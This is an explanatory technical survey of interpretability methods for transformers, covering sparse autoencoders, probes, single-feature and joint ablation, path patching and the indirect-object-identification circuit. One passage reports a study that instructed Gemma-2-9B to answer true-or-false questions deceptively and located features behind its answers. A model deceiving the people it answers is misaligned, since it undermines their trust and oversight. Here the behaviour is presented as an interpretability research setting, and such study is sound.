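# Locating concepts in transformers: single-feature ablation, joint ablation and path patching

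## Concepts, features and interventions in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network used in most current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to produce a score for every possible next token. The layers apply rules that are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those rules from the network's internal state. One of its basic tasks is to locate the part of that state that represents a given concept, such as "past tense", "Paris" or "left of".

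A network can hold information that has no effect on its output, so finding information in the state does not show that the network uses it. Researchers therefore intervene by removing or replacing part of the state during a run and measuring how the output changes. The meaning of the result depends on which part they chose and what they put in its place, and both choices require some knowledge of how the parts of a transformer fit together.

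### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Most later work uses the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave of it: the stream is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the input) and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each adds its output to the sum. After two layers the vector at a given position is

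h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

where h₀ is the embedding, A₁ and A₂ are the summed outputs of the attention heads in each layer, and M₁ and M₂ are the outputs of the MLPs. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

The components of the model are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the position it writes to and a key at that position and every earlier one, and the match between query and key sets a weight for each position. The head then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from (queries and keys) is separable from what it takes (values). An MLP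 layer applies the same non-linear function to each position's vector and adds the result at that position, so it moves nothing between positions. Any concept that depends on two different words therefore has to pass through at least one attention head.

An experimenter can subtract A₁ because it is a separate term in the sum. The model computes M₁, A₂ and M₂ from sums that include A₁, so removing A₁ during the run changes them too. The measured effect of removing a component therefore combines the loss of its direct contribution to the output with the resulting changes in later components. This picture is slightly inaccurate because each layer rescales the vector before using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the rescaling as a fixed factor for a given input, which is reasonable unless an intervention changes the vector's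 length by a lot.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single coordinates of the residual stream seldom correspond to anything a person would name, but many concepts correspond to a direction in the vector space. Activations extend further along that direction when the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the output accordingly. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation with known counterexamples, not a law. Models also appear to represent more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap and nobody can read them off one by one.

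A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to pull the directions apart. It rewrites an activation x, taken at one place in the model, as

x = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b + ε

Here each dᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary, fᵢ is a non-negative number for its strength on this input, b is a constant bias and ε is the error, the part of x the SAE fails to reconstruct. The dictionary has many more directions than x has dimensions. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the fᵢ, so only a few fᵢ are non-zero on any one input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE might find directions for "personal pronoun", "indirect object" and "playing sports" on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me".

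Such a direction is a feature, and it is what an experimenter can remove. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the word for the encoded property, so that "animal" and "pet" are features of the token "dog". Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to be causally relevant to its concept as well as predictive of it. A direction newly found by SAE training has not yet been shown to meet that definition, even if someone has labelled it with a concept.

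*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes the decomposition as an approximate equality, omitting the error term ε, while *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) includes it explicitly. The term matters for ablation because it stays in the residual stream when features are removed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) remove a set of features by subtracting only the products fᵢdᵢ. Their SAE had 16,384 features for layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B model, and its normalised squared error was 0.21. Feature ablation therefore could not remove roughly a fifth of the signal, and some of a concept may be in that part.

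### Four meanings of "the model represents C here"

A researcher who says that a model represents concept C at some place may mean any of four things. C may be decodable there, so that an observer could predict C from the activation. C may be used there, so that the output depends on the information about C in the activation. That part of the model may be necessary, so that the behaviour fails without it, or sufficient, so that supplying it alone produces the behaviour. In 2023, Harding gave separate criteria for decodability and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares these with its own criteria, which require that the activations bear information about a property and that the system use that information for the task.

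Researchers usually test decodability with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. A probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with sentence encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some encoders only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on these encoders' sentence vectors still distinguished past from present tense with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probe accuracy was barely higher, at 80 to 83%, for encoders trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from pretrained word vectors, since probe accuracy was only 60 to 63% for encoders that started with random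 ones.

Those encoders used older, non-transformer designs, but the same gap appears in a transformer. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They ranked SAE features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The features most aligned with the probe therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but a minority of them accounted for most of it.

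Ablating a direction tests whether that direction is necessary, which is a weaker claim than that the information it carries is necessary. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with two coordinates. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss. The model also fails if later layers read the first coordinate, even though the layer still contains y, and is unaffected if they read the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needed y. In a small transformer trained to track the nesting depth of brackets, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe still scored 100%. Testing whether the information is necessary requires removing every copy of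 it.

A part can also be sufficient for an output without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If two routes each carry the whole signal and the output needs only one of them, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so removing one at a time finds neither. If the output needs two parts together, each is necessary but neither is sufficient, and removing one at a time finds both. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, meaning a set of parts and connections that jointly produce a behaviour, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

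### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation removes the contribution of a feature or component by setting it to zero, to its average over a set of inputs, or to its value on another input. Joint ablation does this to several features or components in the same run, so it can reveal two routes that each compensate for the loss of the other.

Activation patching replaces the value of one component during a run with the value that component had when the model ran on a different prompt. Everything later in the network responds to the new value. If the two prompts differ in only one respect, a change in the output suggests that the component carries information about that difference.

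In path patching, the experimenter changes the output of one component, the sender, and passes the change only to chosen later components, the receivers. This separates the sender's direct influence on a receiver from influence that travels through other heads.

### Relational concepts

A relational concept holds between things, unlike "red", which describes a single object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example "heavier than". Order also matters for relations such as "left of" and "is a kind of", since a dog is a kind of animal but an animal is not a kind of dog. "Opposite of" is symmetric, but the model must still represent which two words belong together.

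The obvious place to start looking for an entity such as Paris is at the positions of its own tokens. A relation has no such obvious place, since it might show up at either item, at the word that expresses it, at the end of the prompt, or in which position an attention head attends to. Adding the items' features together doesn't capture the relation either. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara, where the sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector is the same whichever animal is perched on the other.

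One remedy they discuss is to transform each item according to its role before adding, so that the pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By for two different matrices A and B. This preserves order, but the concept "duck" now has two directions, one for each role. An SAE is likely to list them as unrelated features, and ablating one leaves the other in place. A second possibility is that no single position holds the relation, and it can be found only by comparing the vectors at two positions. How far trained transformers use either scheme was an open question when Wattenberg and Viégas wrote, but under both, a test of one feature at one position could find nothing even though the model handles the relation well.

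A model does not always use the information that a probe can decode from its hidden state. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs questions about whether one event causes another with the same questions reversed, and compares a probe on the hidden state with the model's own answers. The probe can identify the direction of causation in cases where the model's yes-or-no answer does not express it.

### The running example: indirect object identification

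The best-known test case for these methods is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

The main measure is the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Anything that raises both scores equally leaves it unchanged. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. For a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

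Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output and identified 26 heads of seven types. Four types matter most for questions about ablation. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Backup name movers | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over much of the copying when the name movers are missing, a case of self-repair |
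| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend to the second "John" (S is for subject) and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |

The other nine heads detect that "John" occurs twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the standard sentences. Adding a third mention of "John" had no such effect. The concept the heads track therefore seems closer to "the name not yet repeated" than to "the person who receives the drink", although both descriptions fit the same name in the standard sentences.

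Ablating every attention head outside the circuit to its average left the model with 87% of its logit difference, which is fair evidence that the circuit is sufficient. But the account is incomplete, because removing some sets of heads, found by a deliberate search, affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference.

This result dates from 2022 and concerns a model that was tiny even then, so larger models may not do the task with the same heads. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested more complex behaviour. Researchers keep returning to IOI because they can test new methods on heads whose roles earlier experiments have described. The circuit's gaps are also documented, the largest being that it leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first left GPT-2 small able to do the task, but ablating all of them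 together did not.

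## Ablating one feature and measuring the effect

Removing a single feature is the simplest way to test whether a model uses it, and requires one extra run per prompt. The experimenter chooses a set of prompts that call for the concept, a contrasting set that do not, a metric, and the token positions at which to intervene. They then remove the feature, measure how much the metric changes, and compare that change with the effects of control ablations. Any of these choices can alter the result, sometimes by a factor of ten.

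### Prompts and contrast prompts

An ablation can only damage performance on a task the model can already do, so the experimenter first measures the model's performance on unmodified prompts. Completing the prompts should also require the concept. For "left of", a prompt might be "The cup is left of the plate. The object on the left is the".

A contrast prompt changes the concept and as little else as possible. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, while an Italian translation identifies the parts that track the language. For the cup and the plate, an experimenter could replace "left" with "right" or swap the two nouns. A feature that only detects the word "left" changes when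 "right" replaces it but not when the nouns are swapped. Using both contrasts helps distinguish a word detector from a representation of which object is where.

Contrast prompts can also supply a replacement value for the feature. This works best when the two prompts differ at only a few token positions. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that such pairs are hard or impossible to write for some behaviours.

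### Metrics

When a task has one right and one wrong answer, the logit difference is usually the best metric. It is nearly linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to it does so whatever the starting value. When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most. Tasks with many wrong answers require a variant. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of a word, and used the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the other 25.

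Accuracy can miss a large change. Suppose that an ablation lowers the logit difference by a third on each of three prompts, and that only two answers are possible:

| Prompt | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Probability of right answer before | Probability after | Right answer still on top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 3.0 | 98.9% | 95.3% | Yes |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95.3% | 88.1% | Yes |
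| C | 1.5 | 1.0 | 81.8% | 73.1% | Yes |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.0 | 92.0% | 85.5% | 100% |

Accuracy stays at 100% after the ablation. Probability falls, but the size of the drop is misleading. Prompt A had the largest drop in logit difference but the smallest drop in probability, because its probability for the correct answer started close to 1.

Accuracy is equally uninformative when the model can't do the task at all. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that GPT-2 small got 99.5% of simple copying prompts right and 0% of addition problems. No ablation could lower the addition score, and only a severe one would noticeably lower the copying score. The log-probability of the right answer could still change on both tasks, though it hardly rises once the model already gives that answer a high probability.

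Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output. If p and q are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

summed over all tokens t. It catches changes that the logit difference misses, such as both names in an IOI prompt becoming less likely together. But it can't tell improvement from damage, and it counts changes that have nothing to do with the concept. The logit difference has a blind spot too. It falls when the right answer loses score, when the wrong one gains, and when general damage flattens every score. Reporting the two logits separately, with the KL divergence beside them, costs almost nothing once the model has run.

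### Token positions

In the first-letter task, a typical prompt ends "dog has the first letter:". Information about the letter starts out at the token "dog", but the model has to answer at the last position. Chanin and colleagues found that attention heads move this information to the last position around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. After that, ablating a feature at "dog" has little effect on the answer, even if the feature detects the letter perfectly, so they restricted their ablations to the first 18 layers.

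A small effect at one position may therefore mean only that the model has already moved the information to another position. Ablating the feature at every position where it is active guards against this, but does not show which position mattered. For a relation, it makes sense to ablate the feature separately at each related item, at the word that expresses the relation and at the last position, and then at all of them at once.

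### Two removal formulas

Subtraction takes away what the SAE attributes to the feature:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Every other feature keeps its strength, and the bias b and the error ε stay in place. Projection takes away everything that lies along a direction:

x′ = x − (x·v)v

Here v has length 1, and may be dᵢ itself, rescaled if necessary, or a direction from a probe. After projection x′·v is exactly zero. After subtraction it usually isn't, because when v = dᵢ,

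x·v = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(dⱼ·v) + b·v + ε·v

and subtraction removes only the first term.

Two overlapping features in two dimensions show the difference between subtracting a feature and projecting out its direction. Let d₁ = (1, 0) with strength 2 and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5, with no bias or error, so that x = (5, 4). Subtracting feature 1 gives (3, 4), which is the contribution of feature 2. Projecting out d₁ gives (0, 4), which also removes part of feature 2's contribution. If feature 1 were inactive, x would be (3, 4), and subtraction would change nothing, but projection would still remove 3 units along d₁.

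Subtraction can therefore leave the concept behind in other features, and projection can damage other concepts. Chanin and colleagues found the first problem in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", so subtracting it there does nothing. A separate feature for the word "short" carries the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with that direction is only 0.12, but it is active strongly enough to contribute about as much along the direction as the general feature does on other words. Ablating the "short" feature lowered the metric by more than 6. After they projected the "starts with S" direction out of that feature, ablating what was left had no significant effect.

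A common mistake is to run x through the SAE, set fᵢ to zero, and replace x with the reconstruction. This changes x by −fᵢdᵢ − ε, so the experiment removes the SAE's error along with the feature. For subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B, *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that ablating the error terms in a circuit completely destroyed the model's performance, although restoring a narrow group of features undid the damage. The cleanest remedy is to add ε back. Another is to compare the ablated reconstruction with an intact one, since both lack ε, but this measures the feature's effect in a model that the SAE has already altered.

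Ablation code can also remove the wrong thing without visibly failing. An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs through a matrix before adding them to the stream. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes a little of every head's output. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured with this code correlated at 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The equivalent check for a feature is that x′ − x equals −fᵢ(x)dᵢ at the chosen positions and zero everywhere else.

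### Replacement values

Subtraction sets the feature's strength to zero. A more general formula sets it to any value c:

x′ = x − (fᵢ(x) − c)dᵢ

| Replacement | Value of c | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Later layers may never have met this state in training |
| Mean | Average strength over a set of reference prompts | Keeps the concept if all the reference prompts contain it |
| Resampled | Strength on another prompt | Brings in information about the other prompt |
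| Optimised | The constant that does least damage on the task | May fit a narrow set of prompts too closely |

Values between zero and the original strength turn the ablation into a series of doses.

Zero is a more natural value for an SAE feature, which is off on most inputs, than for an attention head, whose output is rarely zero. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over reference prompts and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation, so its effect depends on the choice of reference prompts. For example, setting a "left of" feature to its average over prompts that all contain "left of" would change very little.

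Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the original value carried to later layers. Spoofing is the harm from the information that the new value introduces, which may be wrong or contradict the rest of the input. Their optimised constant reduces spoofing as much as any fixed value can. If a replacement is drawn without regard to the input, its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. In practice, the search for the best constant starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation data no longer improves.

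Li and Janson tested these options on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the IOI task. For the median component, the optimised constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage measured with the other methods came from spoofing. These figures are for whole components, and the gap could be smaller for sparse features.

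The ranking of components sometimes stays the same when the ablation method changes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall, and the first MLP layer ranked highest under both zero and mean ablation. In other cases the ranking changes, as in the post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*. Running at least two methods shows whether the ranking depends on the method.

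### Controls

Any change to the residual stream may lower performance a little, so the experimenter needs to compare the effect of removing the target feature with the effect of removing control features. The controls should come from the same SAE and match the target in how often and how strongly they are active. An unmatched random feature is usually inactive on the test prompts, so removing it changes nothing, and even a trivial effect from the target looks large by comparison.

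In a worked example, Huang chose the five attention heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts, then measured their effects on the other half. Ablating them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws reached 0.412.

Repeating the ablation on an unrelated task tests whether its effect is specific to the concept. Huang measured the effect of ablating the same five heads on addition and subtracted it from the effect on copying. Random sets of heads matched this difference in about 8% of draws, and in 27% when he repeated the experiment with 500 examples. Although the five heads clearly matter for copying, they may matter just as much for other tasks.

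Testing a related task can narrow the interpretation further. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, removing one French-specific feature from Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Measuring only French output might have suggested that the feature held the model's knowledge of French.

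When an experimenter tests thousands of features, some will pass any fixed threshold by luck. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera compares runs with and without each feature and limits the share of false discoveries across the dictionary. The method also lets the experimenter stop collecting data at any point without raising the error rate.

### Single-token features in six language models

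In July 2026, Cho, Wu and colleagues published a large test of single-feature ablation in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They analysed 3.9 million features from six language models and three SAE families (groups of SAEs that share a training method). They looked for features that respond to one word, such as "Manhattan" or "triangle", and its variants, because there is little doubt about what such a feature stands for.

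For the ablations, they selected features whose directions lie close to the embedding of a single token, which gave 1 to 328 features per layer. They ran the models on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, subtracted fᵢdᵢ where a feature was active, and recorded the change in the logit of that feature's token. The controls were other features from the same SAE whose average strength was within a factor of two of the selected feature's.

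Ablating the feature lowered the token's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 layers, after a correction for the number of tests. The controls had almost no effect. Of the 30 layers without a significant difference, 24 were in one model, Gemma-3-1B.

A statistically significant effect can still be small. The median fall in the logit was 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.0024 in Gemma-2-2B with Google's GemmaScope SAEs, a fall that lowers a token's odds by about a quarter of one percent. The average effect in that Gemma model grew with depth, from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. Effects also varied with the kind of word. The logit moved by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features but only 13% of content-noun features, which were by far the largest group.

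The choice of features could explain part of this. Subtracting a direction that resembles a token's embedding may lower that token's logit for purely geometric reasons. Cho and colleagues therefore added controls matched as closely as possible to the target features in their alignment with the embedding, and the target features still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine tests. But in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the match was poor and the controls lowered the logit by 1.3, compared with 1.9 for the target features, so geometry may account for much of the effect there.

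The metric also limits what these results show. These features are active mostly on their own token, so the experiment measures the model's score for repeating a word it has just read, which is seldom the correct next word. A fall in this score shows that the feature contributes to it, but not that the model can no longer process the word correctly.

Cho and colleagues also multiplied the activation at the layer where they ablated the feature directly by the output matrix, and checked where the token ranked among all tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest median fall in logit, the rank stayed within twice its original value for 98% of features, compared with 71% in Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs. The rest of the activation in Llama therefore usually still pointed to the token, so these features would seem important if judged only by the logit but redundant if judged only by the rank.

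The measured effect of an ablation depends on the choice of SAE, even for the same word in the same model. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 with a GemmaScope SAE and by 2.72 with an SAE from another family. Each ablation removes a feature from one particular SAE, and another SAE may divide the same information among its features differently.

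### Eight features in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested a smaller set of features in an image classifier. The model is a convolutional network, not a transformer, and identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. It divides each image into a grid of 49 locations. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the last set of activations before the model averages over the grid and picks a class, then chose eight features by eye, for parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Each feature was tested on the 50 image patches where it was most active.

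Removing a feature at its strongest location lowered the correct class's logit by 0.007 on average. Removing it at all 49 locations lowered the logit by 0.098, and by 0.237 for the most influential feature, which responds to parts of the Boeing 747. No removal changed any prediction. Sharma compared each result with an intact SAE reconstruction. Since the SAE captured 99.8% of the variance, its reconstruction error is unlikely to have affected the result much.

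Blurring the image had far larger effects. When Sharma blurred the three-by-three block of locations around a feature's strongest patch, the correct class's logit fell by 4.5 and 22% of predictions changed. Blurring a random block lowered the logit by 1.1 and changed 4.5% of predictions. Blurring removes everything visible in the area, so the comparison doesn't isolate the feature, but it shows that the classifier relies on those regions.

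Later components can't have compensated for the removal, because only the averaging step and the final classifier come after it. The remaining evidence must already have been in the other features and locations. The random-feature control is weak because the design didn't require the random feature to be active, so a near-zero effect was expected. The eight hand-picked features may also be unrepresentative of the other 8,184. Removing a single feature does sometimes have a large effect, as with some spatial-relation features in language models.

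### What a single ablation measures

If m is the metric, a single-feature ablation measures

Eᵢ = m(x) − m(x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ)

while every other feature remains in place and every later component can respond to the change. A value of Eᵢ well above that of matched controls is good evidence that, on these prompts, the output depends on this feature's contribution. A value near zero means only that the model can do without the contribution as long as it has everything else, not that it can do without the concept. In Sharma's classifier, removing the feature for the windows of business jets everywhere in the image lowered the right class's logit by 0.04, and blurring the area around those windows lowered it by 4.2.

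## Working out why the effect of one ablation is small

A toy calculation shows how removing one feature can have no effect even when the model relies on the concept. Suppose three features each carry the signal for a concept with strength 0.8, and later layers respond to their sum only up to a ceiling of 1.5:

logit difference = 2 · min(sum, 1.5)

With all three features, the sum is 2.4 and the logit difference is 3.0. Removing one leaves a sum of 1.6, which is still above the ceiling, so the logit difference stays at 3.0. Removing two leaves a sum of 0.8 and lowers the logit difference by 1.4. Removing all three lowers it by 3.0. Someone who tests the features one at a time measures no effect each time and may conclude that none of them matters. Ceilings are plausible in a transformer; for example, an attention weight can't exceed 1.

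A small effect can also be an accurate measure of a feature's contribution. If twenty features each add 0.15 to the logit difference, removing any one of them lowers it by 0.15, and the twenty separate effects add up to the joint effect of 3.0. But if two features are in series, so that the second works only when it receives the first one's signal, removing either one lowers the logit difference by 3.0. The separate effects then add up to 6.0, twice the joint effect, so they are not shares of the behaviour.

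| Arrangement | Effect of removing one | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three parallel carriers with a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Twenty carriers that add up | 0.15 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Two carriers in series | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Features that don't matter | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction between features is the effect of ablating them together minus the sum of their individual effects. Without the joint ablation, features that carry the same concept in parallel look exactly like features that don't matter. A near-zero effect from a single ablation may therefore mean that the feature is irrelevant, that the SAE divided the concept among several features, or that later components of the model compensated for the removal.

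### How an SAE can divide a concept

A larger or sparser SAE often splits a single concept into several features, which researchers call feature splitting. In an SAE for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Removing the lower-case feature can't affect a prompt about "London". If half the prompts contain capitalised words, the average effect is half the effect on the prompts where the feature is active, so it helps to look at those prompts separately.

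To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a feature raised the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03.

Absorption is harder to notice. It happened to the word "short" in the layer 3 SAE, where the general "starts with S" feature stayed off and the feature for "short" carried that information instead. The training penalty on total feature strength causes this. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation contains one unit of each. Two separate features need a total strength of 2 to reconstruct it, but one feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by leaving the general feature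 off.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they were active independently. When the second could be active only when the first was, the SAE learned a version of the first that stayed off whenever the second was on, and a version of the second whose direction combined both. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

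Their experiments on language models cover only spelling, but relational concepts form hierarchies too. Every case of "left of" is also a case of "spatial relation", so an SAE could lower its total activation in the same way, by leaving a general "spatial relation" feature off when a "left of" feature is active. Ablating the general feature would then have no effect on "left of" prompts. One way to check is to train a probe for the general concept and look for prompts that the probe classifies correctly while the feature is off.

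How much absorption researchers find depends on how they measure it. Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if ablation revealed one substitute feature with an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other, so they probably missed cases where the effect is spread over several features. The benchmark SAEBench uses a newer measure, which counts a case if one substitute contributes most of the activation along the concept's direction. In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák compared the two measures on whether a word is capitalised. The newer measure found a dominant substitute for 12% of words, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation measure found none among 727 words in Gemma-2-2B or 273 in Gemma-2-9B, even though the larger model answered correctly 91% of the time. He suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several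 features, in which case removing any one would have little effect. His evidence covers only capitalisation, because his samples for the other properties were too small.

Conversely, one feature can mix several concepts. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes an "Einstein" feature that earlier researchers had broken down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person". Removing a separate "German" feature would leave the "German" component of the "Einstein" feature in place.

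Some concepts also need more than one dimension. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, so that each day is a pair (cos θ, sin θ). Removing the first coordinate leaves sin θ, which still differs for each day, so a later layer could in principle distinguish the days. Engels and others, whom Chanin and colleagues cite, found that not all features in language models are one-dimensional.

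Even if a feature captures the whole concept at one place, the same information may exist elsewhere. Attention heads may already have moved it to another token, as they do around layer 18 in the first-letter task, and a later layer can compute it again from the original words. Any part of the concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct also stays in the residual stream, though some methods build additional features from it.

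### Repeating an ablation with a second SAE

If an SAE's features belong to the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should contain features whose removal has the same effect. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* with two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are transformers that turn an image into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed, sampled 128 features from each, and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

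For each pair, Li removed the first feature, separately removed its match, and recorded how each removal changed the encoder's output on 500 new images. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes, the error is

error = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

summed over the images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Average number active per token | Pairs that passed |
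|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so these passes are very unlikely to be coincidences. But the pass rate depends heavily on the setting. In a preliminary run on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, 41% of pairs passed, so halving the number of features raised the rate by almost 30 percentage points.

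Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still have different effects, because they may be active on different parts of an image or with different strengths. At the layer where Li removed them, the error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between their strengths across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1, c = 0.96 and ρ = 0.9, the error is 0.27, just above the limit, although the directions match closely. Applying the limit of 0.25 at this layer predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

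Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE. In the setting with the highest pass rate, this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852. Most of the features that failed therefore had no good equivalent in the second SAE, even as a combination of features.

A single ablation result therefore depends partly on the training run that produced the SAE. Li did not test language models, and his measure compares whole changes in the output rather than testing whether a particular behaviour persists. Still, when only 12% of removals carry over to another SAE trained the same way, a small effect from one feature is weak evidence about the concept. It is sensible to repeat the test on an SAE trained with a second seed, if one is available.

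### A study that replaced ablation with steering

In *Many Are My Names* (August 2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues looked for features that distinguish Gemma-3-4B's default assistant from the characters it plays or writes about. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they already associated with it. They abandoned ablation, reasoning that other features may carry the same information and that the model can recover it from other tokens.

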